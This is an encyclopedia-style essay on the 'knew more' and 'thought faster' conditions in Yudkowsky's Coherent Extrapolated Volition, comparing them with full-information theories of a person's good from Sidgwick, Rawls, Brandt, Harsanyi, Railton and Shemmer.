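# "Knew more" and "thought faster": idealized knowledge and reasoning in extrapolated volition

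## What it means to extrapolate someone's volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky put it forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would act on what human beings would want under certain improved conditions, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. The first two conditions are that people "knew more" and "thought faster".

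Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man named Fred and two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this has several options: tell Fred, open both boxes so that he can look, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake and learn from it. Yudkowsky doesn't choose among these. He claims only that a helper who hands over box A and considers the matter closed has not really helped Fred, and he gives four ways of stating what went wrong:

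1. Opening box A disappoints Fred, and opening box B would have made him happier.
2. Anyone could predict that Fred, having taken box A, will later wish he had taken box B, while a Fred who took box B would be content with his choice.
3. Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it, and picked box A only because he guessed that the diamond was there.
4. If Fred had known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen box B.

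In this story the four statements are true or false together, but in other cases they can differ. Suppose Fred puts box A on a shelf and dies without opening it. He feels no disappointment or regret, so the first two statements are false, but the third and fourth are still true. The third describes something Fred already wants, and the fourth describes what he would have chosen if he had known one more fact. "Knew more" depends on the fourth statement, though Yudkowsky repeatedly gives predicted regret in his essay as a further reason to overrule what someone asks for.

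Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he reaches for box A. His decision is box A. Extrapolation means inferring Fred's volition from his decision and whatever else one knows about him. With the boxes, the inference is so easy that people skip over it and say "Fred wants box B". It is harder to ignore if Fred comes from an isolated people who have never heard of artificial intelligence and the question is how he would want someone to program one, since he would need years of education before he could answer.

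An AI that served volitions would need an explicit procedure for finding them, which Yudkowsky calls "the dynamic". It takes a readout or an approximate model of Fred's mind, together with the AI's other knowledge, such as which box holds the diamond, and outputs a reading of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky describes the step in between only as "something complicated". He also warns that the name doesn't guarantee that the procedure finds Fred's volition, since a programmer could give the same name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

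### "Knew more" and "thought faster"

Yudkowsky defines CEV "in poetic terms" as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster ...". The AI acts "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Under the definition's closing phrases, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted", people's own wishes determine which of their desires count and can rewrite the procedure.

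Yudkowsky uses the diamond example again to explain "knew more". Fred says he wants box A, but if he knew one further fact, he would predictably say he wants box B.

In the example for "thought faster", you want a banana and plan to get it with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. If you spent another week on the problem, you would predictably see, and prefer, a simple method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. You could work this out from what you already know, without being told anything new, so "thought faster" needs to be a separate clause from "knew more".

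Yudkowsky then "arbitrarily" extends "think faster" to cover thinking smarter, by which he means straightforward changes to a person's existing mental processes so that they use more computing power or more neurons. This is a large addition, because Fred could ordinarily spend an extra week on a problem but has no ordinary way to acquire more neurons.

The third condition, "were more the people we wished we were", corrects for traits people would change in themselves if they could, as when a man who kills out of hatred would be horrified by the killing once the hatred had faded. The last, "had grown up farther together", requires the AI to model people developing together, since a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.

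In both main examples, new knowledge or more thought changes how someone pursues a goal, but not the goal itself. Philosophers distinguish final desires, for things wanted for their own sake, from instrumental desires, for things wanted as a means to something else. Fred wants box A only as a way of getting a diamond, and the banana-seeker wants ropes and sticks only as a way of getting a banana. (Fred may want the diamond in order to sell it, which would make the diamond a means too, but the example works the same way.) If the two clauses only ever changed instrumental desires, they would be fairly uncontroversial. Yudkowsky expects them to do more. He writes that people may want things which, with more knowledge and faster thought, they would not want to want, and he intends the procedure to include moral argument along with everything else that changes people's choices. Neither example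 shows what happens when information or reflection changes a final desire.

The same limit affects Yudkowsky's claim that both clauses bring people's wishes closer together. He observes that added knowledge removes disagreements based on different guesses about simple facts, and that better thinking removes those based on poor solutions to problems. That is plausible for people who share an end and differ about the means, but knowledge can also create conflict between people whose ends compete. Suppose two people each want the diamond for themselves, and one believes it is in box A while the other believes it is in box B. They have no quarrel because they ask for different boxes, but once both learn the truth, they want the same one. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how much disagreement facts would remove, and he accepts that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent.

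### What the procedure would compute

Yudkowsky meant to extrapolate volition from a detailed model of each person's mind, not from trends in the wishes of current and past humans, as a correspondent had asked. He described the result in principle as what would happen if someone reached in and upgraded you, "inserted new knowledge, had you sit down and think for a year", then watched what your opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. Inserting knowledge corresponds to "knew more" and the year of thinking to "thought faster", although a year of thinking adds time and doesn't increase speed.

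These operations define a target for the AI to estimate, and nobody would perform them on a real person. The AI can estimate the target without full information, as with any factual question. Yudkowsky thinks perfect prediction of a person is impossible, partly because quantum events would send copies of the same person down different paths. He also worries that a simulation detailed enough to be accurate might itself be a conscious person, so a ban on creating such simulations could limit accuracy. He hopes for reliable predictions about broad features of the outcome. For instance, an approximate extrapolation might give 99% confidence that a perfect one would show between 78% and 82% of the population agreeing on some proposition. He thinks that might be enough for his purpose, a limited set of emergency measures that leaves the rest of the future to humanity.

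Three quantities describe how far an extrapolation can be trusted:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were.
- Spread is the unpredictability of the result, as when you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it and would complain if you didn't.

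Muddle can affect even the simplest case. Fred might refuse to consider that the diamond is in box B, refuse to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and still be indignant when box A turns out to be empty.

A volition is at short distance if you would readily accept it once somebody explained it. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument to accept it, but it would then look obvious in retrospect. At long distance, your present self would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks people who help their friends should stop at short distance, because human beings extrapolate badly and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives to help them. For the AI, he suggested that distance should weaken a recommendation to do something much faster than it weakens a warning. If incomprehensible future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, that is a poor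 reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists. He called distance and the other two quantities ad hoc. Later in the same essay, he withdrew the suggestion that rules of this kind belong in the AI's starting procedure, because they might make the first version too hard to replace.

Extrapolation also needs a starting point, which the first two clauses provide. A different correspondent asked whether the AI should look for the wishes people would have once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that the AI can't tell which version of a person is wiser without consulting that person's own judgment of wisdom, and it can't consult the wiser version's judgment before finding that version. But it can ask what the person would mean by "wisdom" if they knew more and thought faster, then put the same question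 to the improved person, and so on, keeping track of the growing distance from the original person. Knowledge and faster thinking can come first because, on this account, one can specify them without already knowing the person's ideals.

### Extrapolation and idealization

Writers on this subject often speak of an "idealized" person, which can mean something different from an extrapolated one. The distinction comes from crazy88, a pseudonymous writer who co-wrote a post on the forum LessWrong comparing CEV with older philosophical theories of what is good for a person, going back to Henry Sidgwick's in 1874. An idealized agent has ideal characteristics, perhaps infinite speed of thought and logical omniscience (believing everything that follows from what one believes), however it came to have them. An extrapolated agent is what the actual person would be like after undergoing specified changes,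 and it need not be ideal in any respect. After your extra week on the banana problem, you are an extrapolated agent, but you may still have overlooked a method that uses two ropes.

crazy88 and the co-author classify CEV as extrapolation. Yudkowsky, commenting under the post, was not entirely happy with the term as they had defined it. It sounded to him like surgery on a mind followed by prediction, and he preferred to speak of "construing" a volition: building an accurate model of how a person makes decisions and then altering that model in precisely specified ways. He took up the post's example of someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, believing it to be water. An accurate model predicts that the person will drink. If the AI can separate what the person finally values from what the person believes, it can put its own beliefs in place of theirs and run the model again, and the person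 now chooses water. He doubted, however, that either idealization or extrapolation in the post's sense would be sufficient, because an accurate model of human decision-making would be a mess, with no tidy set of goals ready to lift out.

### The later restatement

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital, a reference website about mathematics and AI, reworks the conditions. In its version, the AI does what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control or a better ability to modify themselves. For a single person, the page reduces this to three directions: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge.

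The first direction corresponds to "knew more", and its example is close to Fred's. A friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring lemonade because you expect your friend would ask for it if they could see inside. But we now have to imagine the person knowing everything a superhuman AI knows, not just one missing fact.

"Thought faster" changes more. In 2004 the extra week of thinking went into a practical problem, finding an easier way to get the banana. On Arbital it goes into arguments, including moral ones. A person who wants revenge on the Capulet family, for example, would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. What changes here looks much more like an end than a means. Speed now matters mainly because it lets a person get through more arguments, so the clause needs a way to tell good arguments from bad.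 The companion page, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, adds the proviso that the arguments must not be "hacking my brain", as a rotating spiral of pixels would if it altered a person's opinions without giving any reason for the change. On that page, an argument is valid if it meets the conditions the person would endorse for separating valid arguments from things that merely change minds. The clause therefore now depends partly on the person's own standards.

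The third direction draws on two of the original conditions. Self-knowledge could have gone under "knew more", while self-control fits more naturally with becoming the person one wishes to be. For example, a campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes believes the motive is kindness, but would drop the campaign after seeing a printout of the bitterness behind it. Yudkowsky used a similar case in 2004, in which Fred decides to murder Steve and explains it as protecting others, when the real cause is hatred. He placed that case under "the people we wished we were". The line between learning a fact about yourself and becoming a better person is therefore partly a matter of classification. If "knew more" includes complete self-knowledge, it is a stronger condition than the one the diamond illustrates.

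*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, describes CEV as what people would want if they were more intelligent, wise, knowledgeable and reflective, less confused, and had more time to deliberate. This divides "thought faster" into greater intelligence and more time, which is fair to what Yudkowsky wrote. It also makes wisdom a starting condition, whereas Yudkowsky, in his reply about wisdom, treated it as something to work out during the extrapolation.

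*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations instead of human flaws, says the two clauses already presuppose accuracy and competence. It adds that people can check both against the world today, which they cannot do with the final output of CEV. This seems right for the original examples, since someone can open box B and someone can try the three ropes. Arbital, however, concedes that even "know more" seems complicated and value-laden. The difficulty is clearer with the Capulets, where no such test could settle whether the person who gave up revenge after the long talk was reasoning better than before.

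## Theories that define a person's good by what they would want if fully informed

For more than a century before Yudkowsky, philosophers had been asking what people would want with better knowledge and reasoning, in order to explain what makes something good for a person. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) uses two examples to show why a person's good can't simply be whatever they want now. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail, so she would gain nothing by getting what she wants. Someone else may have no wish to taste pineapple but would benefit from trying it, because they would love it after one bite.

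A full-information theory bases a person's good on the desires they would have with accurate information about the world and about what their options would be like. Sobel stresses that, on this view, the informed desire makes the thing good for the person rather than revealing a good that exists anyway. David Enoch has argued that people who hold this view have no good reason to idealize desires. Sobel traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who held that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option does more for their well-being. Rosati (1995) calls the later versions "Ideal Advisor" theories.

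### Sidgwick and Rawls

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), starts from Thomas Hobbes's view that a person's good is whatever that person desires. He considers only what a man wants for its own sake and for himself, not for others. Even so, a man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him. Sidgwick explains that the man foresees the bad effects but doesn't feel them in advance, so they influence his present desire too little. People also sometimes get what they wanted and find it disappointing. The knowledge that corrects desire must therefore let a person feel an outcome in advance as well as predict it.

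Sidgwick then asks what is good for a man on the whole, with all the consequences counted. He doesn't accept the absence of later regret as proof that a man chose well, because some conduct changes what people want. A man may come to prefer a lesser good, never regret it, and live until death "the life of a contented pig" when he might have been something better. Sidgwick therefore defines a man's future good on the whole as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of all the courses open to him. Yudkowsky's appeal to predicted regret has the weakness Sidgwick identified, since it catches Fred's mistake about the diamond but would miss a mistake that turned Fred into someone who was happy with it.

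On this formula the man gains foresight and a vivid imagination, and his good is whatever his existing impulses would then lead him to want on the whole. Sidgwick thought this definition intelligible, and noted that it rests entirely on actual or hypothetical facts, with no separate judgment of value. But he preferred a different one, because he found it closer to common sense that a calm desire for one's own good has authority over a conflicting impulse. He defined a person's ultimate good as what they would desire if their desires were "in harmony with reason" and they considered only their own existence. This reintroduces a judgment about what reason requires.

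In *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition 1999), Rawls takes the formula that Sidgwick did not adopt and applies it to whole plans of life. He holds that a person's good depends on their rational plan, which he identifies in two stages. He starts with principles of choice that apply to everyone: use effective means, prefer a plan that achieves everything another plan does and more, and prefer the plan more likely to succeed. For example, a traveller who can do in Paris everything they wanted to do in Rome, and more, should go to Paris. These principles usually leave several plans to choose from. The rational plan is the one the person would choose from these after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry out each plan. Rawls assumes that this person makes no errors of reasoning and isn't mistaken about what they really want.

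A person's good still depends on their own more fundamental desires, and Rawls offers no formula for weighing these against each other. But information can remove some desires. Someone who wants to prove that π is algebraic will lose that desire on learning that π is transcendental. Other desires come from overgeneralizing or from past deprivation, and may lose their appeal once the person sees where they came from, an idea Rawls credits to Richard Brandt. A desire with an unfortunate origin can still be rational if it fits well into the person's plan.

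Rawls distinguishes the plan a person would choose with full information, which determines their real good, from the best plan they can make with the information they have. Because deliberation takes time and effort, he thinks a rational person stops when further thought is no longer worth it, even if their plan still falls short of the fully informed one. "Thought faster" would reduce that time and effort, so a mind that could do a week's thinking in a minute would have reason to deliberate much more.

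### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) replaces the perfectly informed chooser with a procedure. He called it cognitive psychotherapy, which is a misleading name, as Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, points out. Brandt borrowed from real therapies only the parts that confront a patient with facts and logic. The procedure goes like this:

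1. Take something the person desires or dislikes for its own sake, leaving aside any thought of its consequences.
2. Gather the information that could affect that desire. Brandt limits it, as Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains, to what the science of the person's day accepts, other factual claims that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic.
3. Have the person bring this information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time.
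4. Keep out every other influence, including somebody's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation.
5. See whether the desire survives. If it would disappear, it is irrational. If it would survive, or if the procedure would create it, it is rational.

Brandt proposed that "rationally desired" could replace the word "good". His definitions depend on what would happen if a desire were put through the procedure, so a desire can be irrational even if nobody ever tests it.

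Brandt excludes the influences in step 4 because each could introduce values unnoticed. Arbital's proviso about arguments that amount to "hacking my brain" addresses a similar problem, but there the person's own standards determine which arguments are valid, while Brandt uses a fixed list. His list is strict enough to exclude a moral argument that called revenge cruel or unjust, though it might allow a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations if the talk kept to consequences.

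The repetition matters because Brandt thinks people learn many of their desires by association. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on his theory, describes the procedure as an attempt to modify idiosyncratic childhood associations by training people to notice differences. An adult who dislikes all dogs because one bit them as a child might lose the dislike after enough reflection on how that dog differed from others. In another of the chapter's examples, a 20-year-old knows that at 60 they will greatly fear dying from lung cancer, but 60 is too far away to worry about, and they have an overwhelming desire to start smoking. They already know the relevant fact, but bringing it to mind vividly and often might extinguish the desire, much as Sidgwick's man might leave the champagne alone if he could feel the after-effects in advance.

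Brandt accepted that some other desires would stay, because people learn them so firmly at an early age that nothing will extinguish them. He wrote, "By my definition these qualify as rational." Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. On this definition, a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the danger has a rational desire to eat, and an alcoholic who can't stop drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends has a rational desire to drink. Brandt could reply that they have not really taken in the facts, but Sennett answers that this would be speculation at best.

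Sennett suggests that there may be three kinds of desire: irrational ones, which the procedure would change; rational ones, which it could produce or strengthen; and those that are neither, which it would not affect. The alcoholic's craving would then count as neither rational nor irrational, but anyone using the test to decide what is good for him would still need to know what to do with such a desire. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that Brandt has at most separated psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, and the test looks unreliable even for that, since the craving passes it.

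The alcoholic also shows a limit of "knew more", because he knows the facts and they don't help him. CEV's third condition, "were more the people we wished we were", might help him, provided he wishes he didn't want to drink.

### Harsanyi's three conditions

The economist John Harsanyi gave a much shorter definition in a 1982 article about rational agents and moral theory. A person's rational wants are the preferences they would have if they knew every relevant fact, always reasoned carefully, and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice", as quoted by crazy88 and their co-author.

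The condition about information is close to "knew more". The condition about care resembles "thought faster", but care reduces mistakes, while speed allows more steps in the same time and may leave the rate of mistakes unchanged. The condition about state of mind has no counterpart in CEV's first two clauses. It would presumably exclude choices made in a rage, such as the killing out of hatred that Yudkowsky placed under the third clause. The definition doesn't specify which state of mind is best for choosing.

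### Why the simple form fails

In its simplest form, a full-information theory counts a thing as good for you if your fully informed self would want it for themselves. crazy88 and a co-author give a counterexample. You want to see a film and don't know when it starts, so it would be good for you to look up the times. Your fully informed self already knows the times and doesn't want to look them up, so this form of the theory implies that looking them up isn't good for you. The same problem arises for maps, lessons and anything else whose value lies in making up for something a person lacks.

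*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) explains how the simple form also goes wrong in the other direction. Theorists began by requiring information about the thing desired. They then added information about all the alternatives, because comparing them may change what a person wants, and the capacity to understand that information. Because descriptions of two films don't tell you how each would affect you, theorists also required experience of the lives in question. Finally, they added rationality about means and ends. Each addition makes the informed self less like the original person. For example, an uneducated labourer's informed self may have learned mathematics and know the joy of proving complicated theorems. That self wants to work on a difficult mathematical question, but doing so has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

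### Railton's advice model

Peter Railton's 1986 version deals with both problems by changing what the informed self has to want. A person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation while fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors in reasoning or in choosing means to his ends. Philosophers call this the advice model, because the informed self is in effect advising the actual self, who lacks the information.

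Railton defines a person's well-being, or non-moral good, by what their informed self would want for them in their actual situation. If you want to see a film but don't know the times, your informed self wants you to look them up. The informed self of a labourer who has never learned mathematics can want to work on theorems himself but want something quite different for the labourer. Railton gives the informed self knowledge and correct reasoning about means, but its final desires change only if the information changes them.

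The example of Fred's boxes fits both the simple form and the advice model of CEV, because an informed Fred would choose box B for himself and would also want the actual Fred to have it. "Our wish if we knew more" could also mean either. The difference would matter in a real AI. People who knew everything a superhuman AI knew might have no use for schools, while the actual population would still need them, so CEV makes much more sense if it is based on what the informed people would want for the uninformed ones.

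Other objections concern the idea of a fully informed self. In a 1994 paper, Sobel doubted that one mind could fairly compare all the lives open to a person. Rosati notes that a person might deny that her informed self is really her. Loeb (1995) argues that no single theory can satisfy both the intuition about motivation and the intuition about knowledge that make these views attractive. Shemmer sets such worries aside and asks whether the informed self's advice would be good.

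### Shemmer's objection

People can want things for each other for selfish reasons. In Shemmer's example, John wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often, which reflects John's goals and not what is good for the neighbour. An informed self whose goals differ from the actual self's might also want things for the actual self for selfish reasons. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because a benevolent person is one who aims at someone's well-being, which the theory is supposed to define. Shemmer therefore imposes conditions that don't mention well-being. The advice must be reasonable, and the theory must yield a definite answer. The actual self must also be able to accept the advice, at least in the sense that someone they reasonably trust could see the justification for it.

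These conditions restrict what the informed self can want. Suppose a man is about to drink what he thinks is gin but is really bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. His informed self can't simply want him to stop wanting the drink, because nothing in his mind would explain the sudden change, and wishing that on him would be unreasonable unless the stakes were extreme. The informed self could instead imagine him with all its own information, but then he becomes identical to the informed self and the cinema problem returns. Shemmer concludes that the informed self may want him to have only those desires he could rationally adopt on being told of the advice, which requires a justification that he, or someone he trusts, could follow.

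Suppose a man wants to drink from a glass without knowing that it contains petrol. Evidence could convince him that it does, and he already wants to stay alive, so he has a reason to accept his informed self's preference not to drink. The same reasoning doesn't work for ice cream. Say he has only ever eaten chocolate, and his informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Tasting vanilla caused that preference but didn't justify it, and no fact about vanilla connects it to something he already wants. Even such a connection may not be enough. The informed self might report that mangoes give exactly the delight he gets from a favourite ice cream, but nobody could check that the two delights are alike. The informed self's tastes will also keep changing as it goes on living, so they can't support a fixed verdict about what is good for him.

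You might reply that he would prefer vanilla too if he tried it. Shemmer answers that if this reply relies on a general desire for pleasure, it uses an idea that desire theories were supposed to explain, and if it relies on the preference he would have, he doesn't have that preference yet, so it can't make anything good for him now. The second answer seems too strong, because full-information theories were always meant to count preferences that a person doesn't yet have, as in Sobel's pineapple case. Shemmer and Sobel disagree about whether the informed self's preference is enough or needs a further justification that the actual person could accept.

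Shemmer admits that his reading of Railton has unwelcome results. In one case, a man wants to see the new Bond film but has a terrible time at it. He would have had a great time at a good drama if he had been in the mood for one. Most people would say that the drama would have been better for him, but the Bond film was a good action film, and no fact he could have checked beforehand would have given him a reason to want the drama. In another case, a man hates gay people, more from deep feeling than from belief. His informed self has lost the hatred after two weeks on an island with a gay man, and wants him to lose it too. If told this, the man would conclude that his informed self had gone mad. On Shemmer's reading, the informed self can't reasonably recommend the change, even though the man would plainly be better off. Shemmer thinks we have to give up either the theory or our intuitions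 about such cases.

Railton defines a person's good by what a psychological process would produce, so Shemmer argues that the process has to make sense by itself. We can't explain why the informed self wants the man to see the drama by pointing out that the drama is good for him. This is a fair reply to someone who says the advice never has to reach the man because it only defines what is good for him.

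This objection has less force against CEV, where an AI acts on the informed wish and nobody has to acquire a new desire. But the worry about autonomy remains, because the AI may do things to people on grounds they could never accept. Yudkowsky's "distance" measures something very similar as a matter of degree, while Shemmer rules out any advice that the person couldn't accept even through someone they trust.

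### How the theories compare with CEV

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Self-chosen ideals | Whose wants | What the output is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick (the informed-desire formula) | Consequences of every open course, vividly imagined | No separate condition | Not included | One person's, for himself | Defining his good on the whole |
| Rawls | All relevant facts, including what each plan would be like | No errors, plus general principles of choice | Only as part of the plan chosen | One person's | Identifying the plan that fixes their good |
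| Brandt | Current science and public evidence, brought to mind repeatedly | Logic | Not included, and evaluative language is barred | One person's | Replacing "good" with "rationally desired" |
| Harsanyi | All relevant facts | Greatest possible care, in a suitable state of mind | Not included | One person's | Saying what they rationally want |
| Railton | Full, vivid information about self and circumstances | No errors in thinking or in choosing means | Not included | One person's, for their actual self | Defining their non-moral good |
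| CEV's first two clauses | More facts; in the later version, all that the AI knows | More time and, by extension, more computing power | Left to the third condition | Everyone's | Deciding what an AI should do |

Most of these philosophers describe a person who has all the facts and makes no mistakes, whereas "knew more" and "thought faster" are comparatives. Using comparatives avoids having to describe a perfectly informed person, but it leaves open how much more knowledge or how much faster thinking is enough. Brandt's account falls in between, because his limit on what the person knows changes with the science of the day.

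The difference in purpose affects how much the objections matter. crazy88 and the co-author point out that a definition of a person's good has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, so one good counterexample can refute it. CEV is a technique for helping an AI find out, with reasonable accuracy, what is of value to people, so it can tolerate some errors. An AI that sometimes sent people to the wrong film would still be useful. But calling something an error assumes that there is a right answer, and if CEV doesn't define what is good for people, something else has to.

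CEV also doesn't have to separate what people want for themselves from what they want for others. Sidgwick leaves out desires for other people's sake, and Sobel notes that full-information theorists usually count only some informed desires toward a person's own good, since otherwise informed self-sacrifice would make no sense. They have struggled to say which desires count. Suppose a mother would still give up a comfortable old age for her child after learning every relevant fact. Railton has to decide whether that wish is part of her own good. CEV includes the wish either way, so an AI that acted on a correct reading of her volition could still leave her worse off.

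## Which facts the "knew more" clause should supply

Yudkowsky explains "knew more" with one fact about a box, while Arbital extends the clause to everything a superhuman AI knows. How drastic the clause is depends on what kinds of knowledge the AI adds and how it decides whether a given fact belongs.

### Kinds of knowledge

Particular facts, such as which box holds the diamond, are the least problematic. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives two more examples. A thirsty man stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. A spectator who wants to see a certain man hanged loses the desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Both changes look like progress, but of a limited kind. The spectator presumably now wants the accused hanged instead, so learning the fact has redirected the desire without changing whatever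 motivated it.

Consequences are harder to supply, because they are usually forecasts. Arbital describes the knowledge to be added as facts and "expected outcomes", which may only be probabilities. Learning about a consequence also changes a want only through the person's other wants. In its version of the orange juice case, Arbital puts poison in the juice and specifies that the person isn't trying to poison themselves. Sometimes the knowledge only weakens the want. Loeb imagines wanting to give up philosophy to become a lifeguard, then learning that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. He expects the desire to diminish but doesn't claim that it would disappear.

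General science changes much more of a person's outlook. After the years of study he would need to design an AI, Yudkowsky's islander Fred would have rejected many of his people's beliefs, and Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would even recognize him. But Fred already wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he has never heard of either. Some wishes also survive the education. In Yudkowsky's case of Fred and Steve, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He later realizes that such beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred keeps growing.

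Supplying facts about a person's own motives requires unusual access to their mind. Yudkowsky proposes to "peek inside Fred's mind-state", which he notes humans can't do, and Arbital describes a hypothetical printout of the campaigner's emotions about green shoes. The printout shows why the campaigner wants a ban, but not whether a ban is a good idea. Suppose the green dye is slowly poisoning the workers who apply it, and the campaigner doesn't know. After seeing only the printout, the campaigner drops the campaign, and the workers keep getting sick. Knowing both facts, the campaigner might continue for a better reason. Learning that the campaign came from bitterness is a good reason to recheck the case for the ban, but it defeats the case only if the case had no other basis, as when Fred's talk of protecting people from Steve turned out to be rationalization.

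Some facts about oneself have no settled effect on what one wants. Arbital describes somebody who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A capable AI could work out what this person would ask for if they learned that their preferences were circular. But the answer might vary wildly with how the AI explained the circularity. If so, Arbital suggests, the AI should do something simpler, such as offering whichever topping they would pick from all three at once. So the instruction to add a fact may be ambiguous even after the AI has chosen the fact.

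Moral facts, if there are any, would be things like "keeping chimpanzees in cages is wrong". Yudkowsky lists that practice among those our descendants might regard as crimes. A contented zoo visitor could learn ordinary facts about how chimpanzees live in the wild and how captivity affects them. Alternatively, the AI could just give the visitor the belief that caging them is wrong. A visitor who wants to do what is right would then want the cages opened, even without learning anything about chimpanzees.

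### Five rules for choosing the facts

The simplest rule is to supply every fact, so that nobody has to choose among them and no omission can mislead. The philosopher Roderick Firth gave another reason for setting no limit. In a 1952 article, he analysed moral judgments in terms of the reactions of an "ideal observer" and argued that you can't define this observer as knowing only the relevant facts. A fact is relevant to whether an act is right only if knowing it could alter the observer's reaction, so the definition would be circular.

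Adding every fact could change what the person values. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in all the lives someone might lead. Sobel objected in 1994, as Murphy (1999) reports, that the limitations this removes help shape what we can value. For example, a mathematician may love working on open problems, but no problem is open to someone who knows every answer. Her informed self may have lost all feeling for that work, and could advise her to give it up for something she would like much less. The advice model doesn't fully solve this, because the informed self can want things for her actual situation and still have lost the interest that made the work worth doing.

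Some defenders of informed desires require less than full information. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they imagine the options accurately. According to Sobel, these philosophers require less because people can see what an option would really be like without knowing every truth.

A narrower rule adds only the facts that would change the choice. It works well for Fred's boxes, since he learns where the diamond is but not how many grains of sand are on the beach. Brandt's procedure is similar, because the person reflects only on information that could affect their desires. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects with the example of a drinker who wants alcoholic oblivion and has read in *The New England Journal of Medicine* what alcohol does to the liver. The article doesn't affect the desire, so by Brandt's standard it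 isn't relevant, and nobody can criticize the drinker for ignoring it. The chapter calls this circular because information counts as relevant if it changes the desire, and Brandt expects it to change the desire if it is relevant.

The narrower rule also fails when facts matter only in combination. Suppose someone about to drink from a glass doesn't know that it contains arsenic or that arsenic is poisonous. Learning either fact alone wouldn't change the person's decision, so an AI that tested facts one at a time would add neither, and the person would drink. To catch such cases, the AI would have to test combinations, and even 20 facts can be combined in more than a million ways.

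Brandt's limit to accepted science and public evidence works for a present-day smoker, since the findings about lung cancer are published, and it excludes private revelations and untestable claims. It gives the wrong result, though, for a smoker in 1900, when smoke was just as harmful but medicine had not yet established the link. The desire to smoke could therefore pass Brandt's test in 1900 and fail it decades later. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008) raise the general question of why we shouldn't count every true fact, including those science hasn't established yet.

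Brandt would presumably answer that he wanted the theory to let people criticize desires with the evidence they could get. He also had a weaker standard. According to Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he called an act "objectively rational" if it uses all the available relevant information, and "subjectively rational" if it uses the beliefs that the agent's own evidence supports. Fred's request for box A could be subjectively rational, so that standard can't be what "knew more" means. But even the objective standard excludes the campaigner's printout, because nobody has public access to another person's hidden bitterness.

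Arbital's rule, that people should know whatever the AI knows, handles the printout and might handle the smoker in 1900. It is also the easiest rule to carry out, since an AI can't add facts it doesn't have. But the AI can be wrong. If it believes the diamond is in box B when it is in box A, its model of an informed Fred will ask for the empty box. Arbital calls for "veridical" knowledge, which rules this out by definition, but the AI can't tell its true beliefs from its false ones by inspecting them. The rule also gives different answers over time, because the informed Fred changes whenever the AI learns something. Finally, the AI will eventually have a belief about what Fred would want, and that belief can't sensibly be an input to the calculation that produces it.

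The last rule adds only what the person would agree to have added. One argument for it comes from Rosati's claim, as Norlin (1995) summarizes it in a review, that a person's good must connect with what they care about. If a woman whose father had Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, doesn't want to know whether she will develop it, the rule would leave that fact out. Leaving it out may matter less than it seems if the AI only models an informed version of her and never tells her the result, but she could still work it out if the AI suddenly started arranging nursing care.

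Suppose Fred refuses even to consider that the diamond is in box B. If the AI needs his agreement to add that fact, he gets the empty box and is furious. The campaigner is a worse case, because bitterness may be why they refuse to look at the printout, and requiring their agreement would then protect the motive that most needs examining. Yudkowsky would probably reject such a rule. He discusses a genie that tries to warn Fred about a dangerous wish, then grants it once Fred orders it to stop talking back, and he sees little moral difference between that and shooting Fred. CEV does have a consent test, but it applies to desires, not facts. The procedure checks whether Fred wants a desire included before it works out his volition.

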